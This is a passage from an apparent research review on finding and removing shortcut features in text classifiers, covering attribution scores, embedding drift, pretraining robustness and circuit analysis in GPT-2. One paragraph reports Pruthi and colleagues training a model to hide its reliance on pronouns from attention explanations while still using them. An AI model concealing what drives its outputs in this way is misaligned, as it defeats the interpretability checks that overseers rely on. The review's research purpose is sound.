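These results come from one training run per model, and the shortcuts were extreme, since artificial tokens completely determined the label. Because every test text contained a shortcut that the model used, the experiment measures how often a method misses a shortcut, but not how often it flags a word that doesn't affect the model's prediction.

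Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, used the gradient's length to examine a whole dataset. They represented each text by its highest-scoring tokens and grouped similar texts. Among 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, 245 contained a numerical rating. One of the five groups captured half of these, and 98% of the reviews in that group contained a rating. When the researchers weighted words by PMI instead, only 12% of the reviews in the best group had a rating, compared with about 10% of the whole sample. A digit such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its PMI is low. Grouping texts by salience can reveal shortcuts that a list of single words would miss.

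### The case against attention

Bastings and colleagues did not include attention, which Wang and colleagues' ranking depends on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention with ordinary words. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Only the articles could reveal the label. An LSTM with attention learned to predict the label with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles.

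The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share was 10.3%. In another version of the dataset, the articles revealed the label only in the first half of each review. These informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. Models with almost the same accuracy could therefore differ completely in which words appeared to matter.

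A likely reason is that each word's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so the model can use an article while attending to the noun after it.

Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can even train a model to hide its reliance on a word. They added a penalty to the usual loss,

−λ log(1 − A),

where A is the share of attention on a set of forbidden words. In one task, a biography's label depended entirely on whether its pronouns were male or female. An LSTM trained normally gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention. With the penalty, their share fell to practically zero, but the model still labelled every biography correctly. Without the pronouns, accuracy was only 63.3%.

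The model in this experiment was trained to mislead, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning produces the same effect. The normally trained model in the experiment put almost all its attention on the right words, but Zhou and colleagues' normally trained model gave the decisive words hardly more attention than chance. Attention can therefore closely match the words a model relies on in one task but not in another, and a user who does not already know which words those are cannot tell whether it has.

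*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that developers who want to know which tokens matter have no compelling reason to choose attention over methods designed for that purpose. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) makes a similar criticism of Wang and colleagues' method and proposes tracing predictions back through individual attention heads. These criticisms do not prove that Wang and colleagues' rankings are wrong, and the method did find most of the gender words in the biographies of surgeons and physicians. But the importance figures in their table cannot show how much BERT relied on the listed words.

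### Looking for the cause in training examples

Attribution scores only cover words in the text being explained. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) extends the search to the training data. Its method, training-feature attribution, finds the training examples that seem to have influenced a prediction most, then scores the words in those examples.

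The test used 100 IMDB reviews that contained numerical ratings. Replacing each rating with its opposite, such as 9 for 1, changed 34% of BERT's predictions, so the model clearly relied on the ratings. The figures below are the share of reviews for which each method put a rating among its top five words.

| Method | Rating number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Gradient | 64% |
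| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Six combinations with training examples | 48–99% |

The best combination found the ratings almost every time, but two of the six did worse than the plain gradient. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut would not know which combination to choose. The plain gradient's score may be too low, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged its components, which did badly in Bastings and colleagues' tests. A PMI ranking of the training data scored 20%, but this is not directly comparable because it came from one list for the whole dataset.

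The team then checked whether the suspicious words affected predictions in a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it. Masking "you", "the" or "is" did so in between 12% and 14%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. A common word may occur several times in a tweet, which could exaggerate the difference. Still, words unrelated to hatred can evidently have a large influence on a classifier, so the trade-off in Wang and colleagues' table does not always hold.

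The team also asked nine graduate students to identify planted shortcuts from ten misclassified film reviews each. The students found 47.0% of the shortcuts with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% when they saw only the influential training examples. Nine people are too few to establish the size of the difference. The students also knew they were looking for words, and the test reviews contained the misleading words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a suitable validation set.

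A later experiment with photographs illustrates how the approach can help explain errors caused by a missing feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training images of sheep, and the network learned to use it. When the network misclassified an image without the patch, an ordinary heat map of that image could not reveal the cause, but examining the training images could. The same should apply when a model misclassifies a text because an expected word is missing.

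### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who did not know what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their experiments used only images, including hand X-rays in which a hospital tag revealed the patient's age group. The team trained some models to rely on the tag and confirmed that others ignored it.

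If attribution scores measured reliance, they should highlight the tag only for models that used it. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the X-rays, the plain gradient scored 0.65 for models that used the tag and 0.56 for models that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, it scored 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. Highlighting the tag for a model that ignores it is a false alarm, which Bastings and colleagues' experiment could not measure.

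The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4. With gradient-based heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut. The heat maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

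*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some of them can work. It is unclear how far either result applies to text. An unexpected word in a ranked list is easier to notice than a faint area in a heat map. But a reader can still overlook a word that seems harmless, as Wang and colleagues' annotators may have done with "Definitely".

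### Tests on newer and larger models

The closest recent re-test covers BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. In it, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, used natural identity words in online comments instead of planted tokens. For each comment, they replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured the change in the probability of the predicted label:

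change = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

Here x is the original comment, and the average is over the versions x′ that mention other groups. The researchers then checked whether 16 variants of attribution scores were higher for the comments with larger changes.

The gradient's length again did well, as did two related scores and occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect. Scores that averaged the gradient's components did much worse, as in Bastings and colleagues' tests, and also did worse than attention. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the half of the comments with the highest gradient lengths had an average change of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking the model whether its predictions relied on bias was far less useful. The model flagged 86 of 4,000 predictions, and these had a lower average change than the rest.

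This is good evidence that some attribution scores can identify individual predictions that depend on an identity word. But the scores were not reliable for choosing the least biased of several models. None consistently matched the simpler method of swapping the identity words in a validation set and measuring the change directly. The scores may not be comparable between models, because training against bias can alter them. In BERT models trained to give identity words less attention, attention became much worse at detecting bias, while the gradient's length remained useful.

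The larger models in the study received instructions and a definition of hate speech instead of being fine-tuned for the task, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuned classifiers of the same size. The identity words were also known in advance, so the study did not test whether the scores could find an unsuspected word in a whole vocabulary.

Attribution scores on generative models are harder to judge when the correct answer is unknown. The usual check is to mask the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this is unreliable, because a large model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or refuse to answer if the altered text looks unnatural. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that a method can score better simply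 because more of the original text remains after masking. It proposes comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of text.

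## How fine-tuning changes what a word means to the model

An attribution score estimates how much a word contributed to a prediction, but not how a word like "performances" came to influence the model. Chew and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves the vector that a network computes for a spurious word in among those of the genuine words for the same label, so that the classification head can no longer tell them apart. They used this idea to derive a score for finding spurious words and four ways of training a model to rely on them less.

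### Neighbours before and after

Their main experiment used the Amazon reviews, in which every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They built a second dataset from Jigsaw's online comments in which every comment containing "people" was toxic. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each biased dataset and, for comparison, on a random sample of the same size.

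To see what a word meant to the model, the researchers fed the word to the network alone, between the markers for the beginning and end of a text, and averaged the final-layer vectors. They did this for all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest similarity to it, and the table lists some of them.

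| Word | Label in training | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | Negative | film, music, online, picture | flawed, disappointing, baffled, wasted |
| "book" | Positive | cook, store, library, material | perfect, benefited, amazingly, remarkable |
| "people" | Toxic | women, person, citizens, group | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |

"Movie" and "book" also drifted when the link to the label held in only 80% or 90% of reviews, though less clearly. Words that were naturally correlated with a label drifted too. Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" included "rosenberg" and "iceberg", and afterwards they included "exquisite" and "remarkable". Of the Jigsaw comments containing "Canada", 94% were toxic, and the word's neighbours changed from "Spain" and "Australia" to "ridiculous" and "stupid".

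Some movement of this kind is a normal part of fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked the vectors of labelled texts during training and found that the groups for different labels start close together and then move apart. Chew and colleagues gave the network each word as if it were a whole review. If the model would classify a review consisting only of "movie" as negative, the vector for "movie" will probably end up near those for "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbour lists may therefore show little more than the model's prediction for the word alone, which Gardner and colleagues had measured directly. The lists are good evidence that fine-tuning attached a label to the word, but they don't establish that the movement causes errors in full reviews.

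Reading words out of context also makes the starting point unreliable. "Cook" was near "book", and "iceberg" near "spielberg", apparently because they are spelled alike. The first neighbours of "gay" were "beard", "bomb" and "dog". Averaging a word's vectors over many real sentences would probably represent its meaning better, but Chew and colleagues preferred a method they could apply to the whole vocabulary.

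### The spurious score

To put a number on the change, they compare the sentiment of a word's old and new neighbours:

score(w) = (1/K) Σ | f\*(nᵢ) − f\*(n′ᵢ) |

Here nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning, n′ᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour afterwards, and K is 100. The function f\* is a reference RoBERTa model, trained on the unbiased texts, that gives the probability that a neighbour is positive (or toxic). If the nearest neighbour before fine-tuning has a probability of 0.7 and the word that replaces it has a probability of 0.1, this pair adds 0.6 to the sum.

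| RoBERTa trained on | "film" | "movie" | "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased texts | 0.03 | 67.4 | 28.72 |
| Unbiased texts | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

The formula can't produce a number above 1, so these figures must be percentage points. "Movie" has a high score only after biased training, while "film", which had no artificial link to a label, stays at 0.03.

The score for "movie" also suggests that the formula can understate a change from neutral neighbours to positive ones. The neighbours of "movie" changed from mostly neutral words to negative ones. If nearly all the probabilities fell, an average fall of 67 points means that the reference model gave the neutral words at least a 67% probability of being positive, on average. A word whose neighbours changed from those neutral words to positive ones could then score no more than 33. The neighbours of "book" changed in that direction, but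 Chew and colleagues report no score for it. The formula also compares neighbours by rank, so a word could get a high score because the same neighbours had changed places.

### Holding the model near its pretrained state

A pretrained model has never seen the task's labels, so it can't have learned that "movie" means a bad review from the biased data. Chew and colleagues therefore tried to keep the fine-tuned model close to it in four ways:

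- Frozen network: train only the classification head.
- Constrained outputs: add a penalty to the loss for the cosine distance between each token's vector in the new model and in the pretrained one.
- Constrained weights: add a penalty of λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², where θᵢ is a weight of the new model and θ₀ᵢ its pretrained value.
- Prompt tuning: freeze the network and train the head together with a sequence of 40 artificial vectors that the network processes along with the text.

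The table compares these with standard fine-tuning, a model trained on unbiased texts, and an existing remedy that retrains only the biased network's head on unbiased texts. The "Biased test" column covers test texts with the same bias as the training data, and the other columns cover unbiased test texts that contain the spurious words.

| Training | Amazon, biased test | Amazon, "book" or "movie" | Jigsaw, biased test | Jigsaw, "people" |
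|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Constrained weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Head retrained on unbiased texts | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| All training on unbiased texts | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

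Prompt tuning did best on the Amazon reviews, at 92.9%, and constraining the weights did best on the Jigsaw comments, at 80.9%. Both came within three points of the model trained on unbiased texts, and neither lost much accuracy on the biased test. Freezing the network reduced accuracy much more.

The retrained head is the best evidence that fine-tuning had made the vectors worse, because this test uses whole reviews instead of single words. If the biased network still computed everything needed to judge a review, training a new head on unbiased texts should have restored its accuracy. With the new head, the network reached only 88.9% on the Amazon reviews, 6.7 points below the model trained only on unbiased texts.

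A shortcut can also form in the head. In the frozen network no word's vector moves, so every spurious score is zero. But its accuracy was 12 points lower on reviews with "book" or "movie" than on the biased test, so the head must have learned part of the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues' classifier, which also had a frozen network, relied heavily on a planted token too. A lower spurious score also doesn't guarantee a better model. Constraining the weights gave "movie" a higher score than constraining the outputs did (4.83 compared with 2.28), but it was 5.6 points more accurate on the reviews with "book" or "movie".

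The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose in practice. Chew and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20,000 on the Amazon reviews and chose 15,000 by comparing accuracy on both kinds of test. Someone who doesn't yet know the spurious words can't make that comparison. Encouragingly, the same value also worked on the Jigsaw comments.

A more recent remedy moves the model back towards its starting point after training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, take the change in each weight matrix and split it into components ordered by size:

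W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each component uᵢvᵢᵀ is a simple pattern of weight changes, and σᵢ is its size. The method keeps the largest components and discards the rest. Tests covered three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets, including toxicity and NLI. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the method narrowed the accuracy gap between texts where the shortcut helps and texts where it hurts by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The best settings kept only 5% to 20% of the components. LoRA, a common method that restricts the update to a few components from the start, did not narrow the gap without losing accuracy.

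Sun and Troitskii suggest that the shortcut sits mostly in the smaller components of the fine-tuning update. They also built a case in which this should fail, by putting a marker in front of every negative IMDB review and no positive one. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on test reviews where the marker was uninformative. Trimming the update raised this to 87%, but only by returning the model almost to its state before fine-tuning, when it already scored 88%. RoBERTa has no such state, because it can't classify reviews until someone trains a classification head for it. Trimming needs no retraining, but using the size of the gap to choose how much of the update to keep requires test data in which the shortcut has already been identified.

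It is also unclear whether shortcuts generally occupy the smaller components. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) looks for spurious personas and political slants in the largest component.

### Finding spurious words without a second dataset

Chew and colleagues searched for unknown spurious words by computing the score for every word in the vocabulary. They had no model trained on unbiased data for this search, so they used the fine-tuned model as the reference. Three annotators then decided by majority vote whether the highest-scoring words were spurious.

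| Dataset and method | Precision, top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, spurious score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Jigsaw, spurious score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Amazon, spurious score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SST-2, Wang and colleagues' method | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

On SST-2, about 26 of the top 50 words counted as spurious, compared with 16 for Wang and colleagues. (A share of 50 words must be an even number of hundredths, so neither 0.53 nor 0.43 can be exact.)

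The two studies used different annotators and different questions. Wang and colleagues' annotators judged each word from sample sentences. Chew and colleagues asked theirs whether a word was "causally related to the labels", and gave "amazing" as an example of a related word and "computer" as an unrelated one. Their instructions do not mention sample sentences. Some words look neutral alone but express a judgement in context, so an annotator who sees no sentences will probably call more words spurious. This may partly explain the difference in precision.

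Precision is also a weak test for a method that ranks the entire vocabulary, because most English words have no bearing on whether a film review is favourable. Fifty words picked at random would probably have a precision above 0.53 by the annotators' standard, although few would influence the model. A high spurious score is meant to show that the model associates the word with a label, but Chew and colleagues did not remove the detected words from real texts to see whether the predictions changed.

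The confirmed words give further reason for caution. For SST-2 they include "not", "problem" and "void". A sentiment model needs "not", so hiding every word on the list would harm it. For Amazon they include "flashy", "average" and "empty", which can express a judgement about a product. The Jigsaw list includes "witches", "pitches", "sprites" and "rites". Chew and colleagues don't report how often these four occur in toxic comments, and their similar endings suggest that the network may have moved them because of their spelling.

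Using a biased model as its own reference can also cause the method to miss the words it is meant to find. In an invented example, an unbiased reference gives "film" a 0.7 probability of being positive and "disappointing" a probability of 0.1. When "disappointing" replaces "film" as a neighbour of "movie", the replacement adds 0.6. If the biased model has learned to treat "film" as negative too and gives it 0.2, the same replacement adds only 0.1. A group of related words with the same bias can therefore make one another harder to detect.

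### What each method requires

The methods so far differ in what they need besides a labelled training set.

| Method | Additional requirements | What it can easily miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (PMI or z-test) | None | Confuses genuine and spurious words |
| Wang and Culotta | 113 to 264 words sorted by hand | Misjudges words without close matches |
| Wang and colleagues | A second set of texts for the same task, and synonyms | Misses shortcuts that work in both sets |
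| Chew and colleagues | The pretrained model, and ideally a reference model trained on unbiased texts | Misses associations from pretraining |

Wang and Culotta's method needs newly sorted words for each new kind of task. A second set of texts is easy to find for product reviews but may be impossible to find for a specialised task. The spurious score uses the pretrained model, which anyone who fine-tunes a model already has. It is therefore the most practical of the three model-based or trained methods for someone with a single unusual dataset.

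The method saves less work than it appears to. It separated "movie" from "film" clearly only when the reference model was trained on unbiased reviews, and anyone who had enough of those could simply train the classifier on them. Without them, annotators judged about half the listed words to be wrong, so people still have to check the list. Because the score measures change, it also can't detect an association that the model already had. For example, "racist" was among the neighbours of "black" before any fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover biases from pretraining.

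### What pretraining protects against

Pretraining gives some protection against shortcuts, depending on the fine-tuning data. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, using word overlap rather than single words. High overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI, but often not in HANS. A BERT trained from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing. The pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%.

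Tu and colleagues found that the pretrained models learned from a few exceptions in the training data that word overlap does not guarantee entailment. Among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, 727 are not entailed even though every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The researchers removed non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not hurt their performance. Pretraining had helped the models to generalise from counterexamples, but they still needed counterexamples in the training data.

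Models need more counterexamples to stop relying on some patterns than on others. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing, using pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. The training data, 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, contained 247 similar counterexamples. Pretraining did not improve BERT's score on PAWS, which was 40.6% from random weights and 36.1% after pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences are longer and have more complex grammar than those in HANS.

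Training on related datasets at the same time raised BERT's PAWS score to 45.9%. This gain also depended on the counterexamples. Removing 228 of them from the Quora data reduced the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs reduced it only to 44.3%.

Tu and colleagues also found that longer fine-tuning helps. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. This seems to conflict with the advice to keep a model near its pretrained state, probably because the training data were different. MNLI contains counterexamples, which the model needs time to learn. Chew and colleagues had removed every positive review containing "movie", so further training could only strengthen the shortcut. Natural correlations usually lie between these cases. For instance, about 8% of the SST-2 sentences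 with "spielberg" are negative. Chew and colleagues don't report how well their remedies work on such data.

These models are small and old by today's standards. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested larger language models with weak (10%) and strong (90%) spurious correlations in mathematics, instruction-following and question answering. The models often, but not always, did worse when the correlation was stronger.

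### When a whole concept carries the correlation

A list of single words can also miss a shortcut spread over many words. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, give the example of restaurant reviews in which most texts about food are positive. A model trained on reviews of burgers and salsa may misjudge a negative review of a "Thai steak", even if that phrase never occurred in training. Words for the same concept have similar vectors, so what the model learns about some of them can carry over to the others. In a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on shoe reviews, the vectors of words for size, colour and style formed separate clusters.

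To measure the effect, the researchers had ChatGPT mark which texts mention a concept. On one concept that people had also marked, ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 90.4% of the time. For two labels, the bias towards positive is

Bias = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₀ − B₀),

where A₁ and B₁ are the model's accuracy on positive texts with and without the concept, and A₀ and B₀ are the same for negative texts. If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 85%, the bias is 10 points. With more than two labels, they average over pairs of labels.

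They fine-tuned DistilBERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the original texts and on filtered versions. Among texts with the concept, the filtered versions kept only those with the more common kind of label, positive or negative. Positive labels were more common for the concepts in the table.

| Concept and dataset | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, filtered | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, filtered |
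|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Yelp | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Food, CeBaB restaurant reviews | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Colour, shoe reviews | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Music, IMDB | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |

Filtering greatly increased DistilBERT's bias for food in CeBaB and colour in the shoe reviews, but barely changed it for food in Yelp, probably because Yelp's texts about food were already mostly positive. The bias for music in IMDB fell. The measure compares different texts, so it can also be high because positive reviews that mention music are easy to classify. The large increases after filtering are therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the values for the original data.

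Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a few words caused the bias. For eight concepts with a noticeable bias, they masked the ten words with the highest PMI for the concept. The average size of DistilBERT's bias fell only from 4.90 to 4.41, but the bias for colour rose from 1.38 to 5.94. Adding texts written by ChatGPT to balance the labels reduced the average more, to 2.74. In one of these texts, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small café to a negative review of a zoo.

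For Llama 2, masking reduced bias almost as much as adding texts. Over ten concepts, the average bias was 4.19 originally, 2.98 after masking and 2.90 after adding texts. The evidence that masking words is not enough therefore comes mainly from the smaller model.

Differences in how the data was filtered can explain why one study found a concept-level shortcut while in another "movie" moved and "film" did not. Chew and colleagues filtered only the reviews that contained "movie" or "book". Reviews that used "film" instead kept their usual mix of labels, so the model could learn to treat the two words differently. Zhou and colleagues filtered by concept, so every word for food came with the same label and nothing in the data separated one from another.

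This kind of shared shortcut is hard to find with the earlier detection methods. Wang and colleagues' synonym test would miss it for "burger" and "steak", as it would for "gay" and "homosexual". The spurious score has the same weakness when the biased model is also used as the reference, because that model gives a food word's old and new neighbours similar probabilities.

In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a small extra network to filter information about potentially misleading concepts out of each text's vector, rather than looking for individual words. On IMDB reviews with balanced concepts, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.8% to 83.5%. The method still depends on a language model to name the concepts, because GPT-4o labels the concept in each review before the filter is trained.

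## The path from word to label inside the network

Chew and colleagues compared a word's vectors before and after fine-tuning but did not trace how the word changes the prediction for a whole review. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this effect in 2025 for actors' names in film reviews. They found a small group of components that carried more than half of a name's effect. They built an attribution score from these components and tried to remove the shortcut by switching some of them off.

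### Actors' names as controlled shortcuts

The ActorCorr dataset consists of IMDB reviews in which one actor's name is correlated with positive reviews and another's with negative ones. Unlike the artificial tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted, actors' names occur naturally in film reviews. The researchers can still control how often each name occurs and how strongly it correlates with the label. Swapping one name for the other doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so if the prediction changes, the name must have caused the change.

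The classifier was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The names occurred in 72 training reviews, about 0.3% of the total. (The paper gives the figure as 0.03% in one place, which would be about seven reviews.) When a test review contained the name tied to the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points.

This would hardly show up on an ordinary test set, because a 33-point drop in accuracy on 0.3% of the reviews would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

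Names in real reviews rarely match a label perfectly, so ActorCorr also allows weaker correlations, such as a name that appears with its label only 80% of the time. The loss falls less when a model relies on such a name. A simple word-weight classifier would give it a weight of only 1.4 (the natural logarithm of four), while the weight of a name that always appears with its label would keep growing.

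### Following a name through GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Every layer adds its output to each token's vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

In each layer, 12 attention heads, each with its own attention scores, move information from other positions to the current one. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. GPT-2's attention heads can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, so the classification head uses the last token's vector, the only one that can contain information from the whole review.

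The classification head produces a raw score, or logit, for each label. The logit difference d is the positive logit minus the negative one, and the probability of "positive" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A logit difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The logit difference is convenient for tracing a prediction because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, each component raises or lowers the difference by its own amount.

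To find the components that carry a name's effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. This method compares two versions of a review, here with different actors' names. The researcher runs the model on both and records what each component computes. In a further run on the second version, the researcher replaces one component's output with the recording from the first, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from one head to the prediction. If the logit difference moves towards its value for the first version, that route carries information about the name. The share of the effect that patching restores is

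(d_patched − d_second) / (d_first − d_second).

Suppose the difference is 2 with the first name and −1 with the second. If patching one head into the second run raises the difference to 0.5, the head has restored 1.5 of the 3 points, or half.

The patching revealed two stages. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the vectors at the name's position. In the late layers, a few attention heads, called label heads, attend to the name and add label information to the final position. The most important is head 2 of layer 11, the last layer (head 11.2).

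In a model that reads left to right, the vector at the name's position cannot contain anything from later words. If a review names the actor in its first sentence, the reviewer's verdict at the end has no influence on that vector. Eshuijs and colleagues describe the result as a premature decision that bypasses the context. The verdict can still reach the final position through other heads, where its contribution is added to the name's. The name changes the prediction only if its contribution outweighs the rest. BERT's heads draw on words from both sides, so a name's vector in BERT can reflect the whole review.

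### How much the circuit explains

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. When Eshuijs and colleagues patched the whole shortcut circuit at once, they restored 57% of the name's effect in one test and 69% in the other. These are large shares for a small part of the network, but the rest of the effect remains unexplained.

Some of the remainder may come from many heads that each contribute too little to qualify for the circuit. Some may also come indirectly, through heads that attend to the words after a name, which can pick up information from it. The total alone cannot separate these possibilities, and someone who inspected only the label heads would miss both.

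The percentages also do not measure how many predictions the circuit controls. If the difference falls from 3 to −1, restoring 57% of the change brings it back to 1.3, which restores the original label. If it falls from 1 to −3, restoring the same share brings it back only to −0.7, and the label stays wrong.

### Head-based Token Attribution

The label heads also provide a way to score words. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so its contribution to the logit difference can be divided among them. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) uses this to trace what the label heads write back to the input. Leaving out the network's rescaling steps, the score of token j is

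HTA(j) = Σ_h a_hj · (x_j V_h O_h) · (w₊ − w₋)

The sum runs over the label heads h. The attention from the final position to token j is a_hj, and x_j is the token's vector when it reaches the head. V_h and O_h are the head's two weight matrices, which determine what it takes from a token and adds to the final position. The last factor is the difference between the classification head's weights for the two labels. A positive score means the head's use of the token favours "positive".

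The table shows how this can differ from a ranking by attention alone.

| Token (invented figures) | Attention | Effect per unit of attention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Actor's name | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The word "the" receives twice as much attention as the name but barely affects the label. Wang and colleagues' ranking doesn't account for what an attention head does with the word it attends to. HTA does, and its sign shows which label the word supports. The length of a gradient can't show this because it is never negative.

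Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and concluded that HTA is effective at detecting shortcuts. Once the heads are known, it also takes little compute, because the model processes the text only once, while the other two methods run the model many times.

However, HTA has an advantage in this comparison because it was developed from experiments on the same kind of shortcut. Path patching needs pairs of reviews that differ in a suspected word, so an auditor can find the label heads this way only after identifying a word to test. With a new dataset, the auditor would have to assume that heads found with one word also process the others. The comparison may also depend on the settings used for the other methods, since integrated gradients was very sensitive to its settings in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

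Like attention, HTA scores positions whose vectors already contain information from other words. A high score for a surname may therefore reflect the first name or an adjective before the name.

### Switching the heads off

If a few heads carry the shortcut, removing their output should weaken it without retraining. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points before the researchers switched off the heads and by 6 points afterwards. This is better evidence that the model relied on the heads than a high attribution score, because they changed the computation and observed the result.

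The label heads to switch off differ between training runs, so anyone who fine-tunes GPT-2 again on the same reviews has to search for them again, and head 11.2 may not be among them.

A head that turns a name into label information may also do so for useful words such as "excellent". *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch languages when a trigger appeared. The ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in encoding the output language had three to six heads in common, or 18% to 43% of the distinct heads on the two lists. Switching off the trigger heads in such a model would probably disturb its normal choice of language as well.

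Another difficulty is that later layers may compensate for a missing head, as Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured it in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, by removing heads that retrieve information from the text. With ten heads removed, changes in the rest of the network offset 0.97 logits of the damage. About half of that (0.51) came from components contributing more to the correct answer, and heads that normally suppress copied words also suppressed them less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier work that traced part of the effect to the network's rescaling steps.

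Compensation can make a head look less important than it is, and it can partly restore a shortcut that someone has removed. Little compensation is possible for head 11.2, because only the last layer's MLP and the final rescaling come after it. A label head a few layers earlier has more of the network after it, so more compensation is possible.

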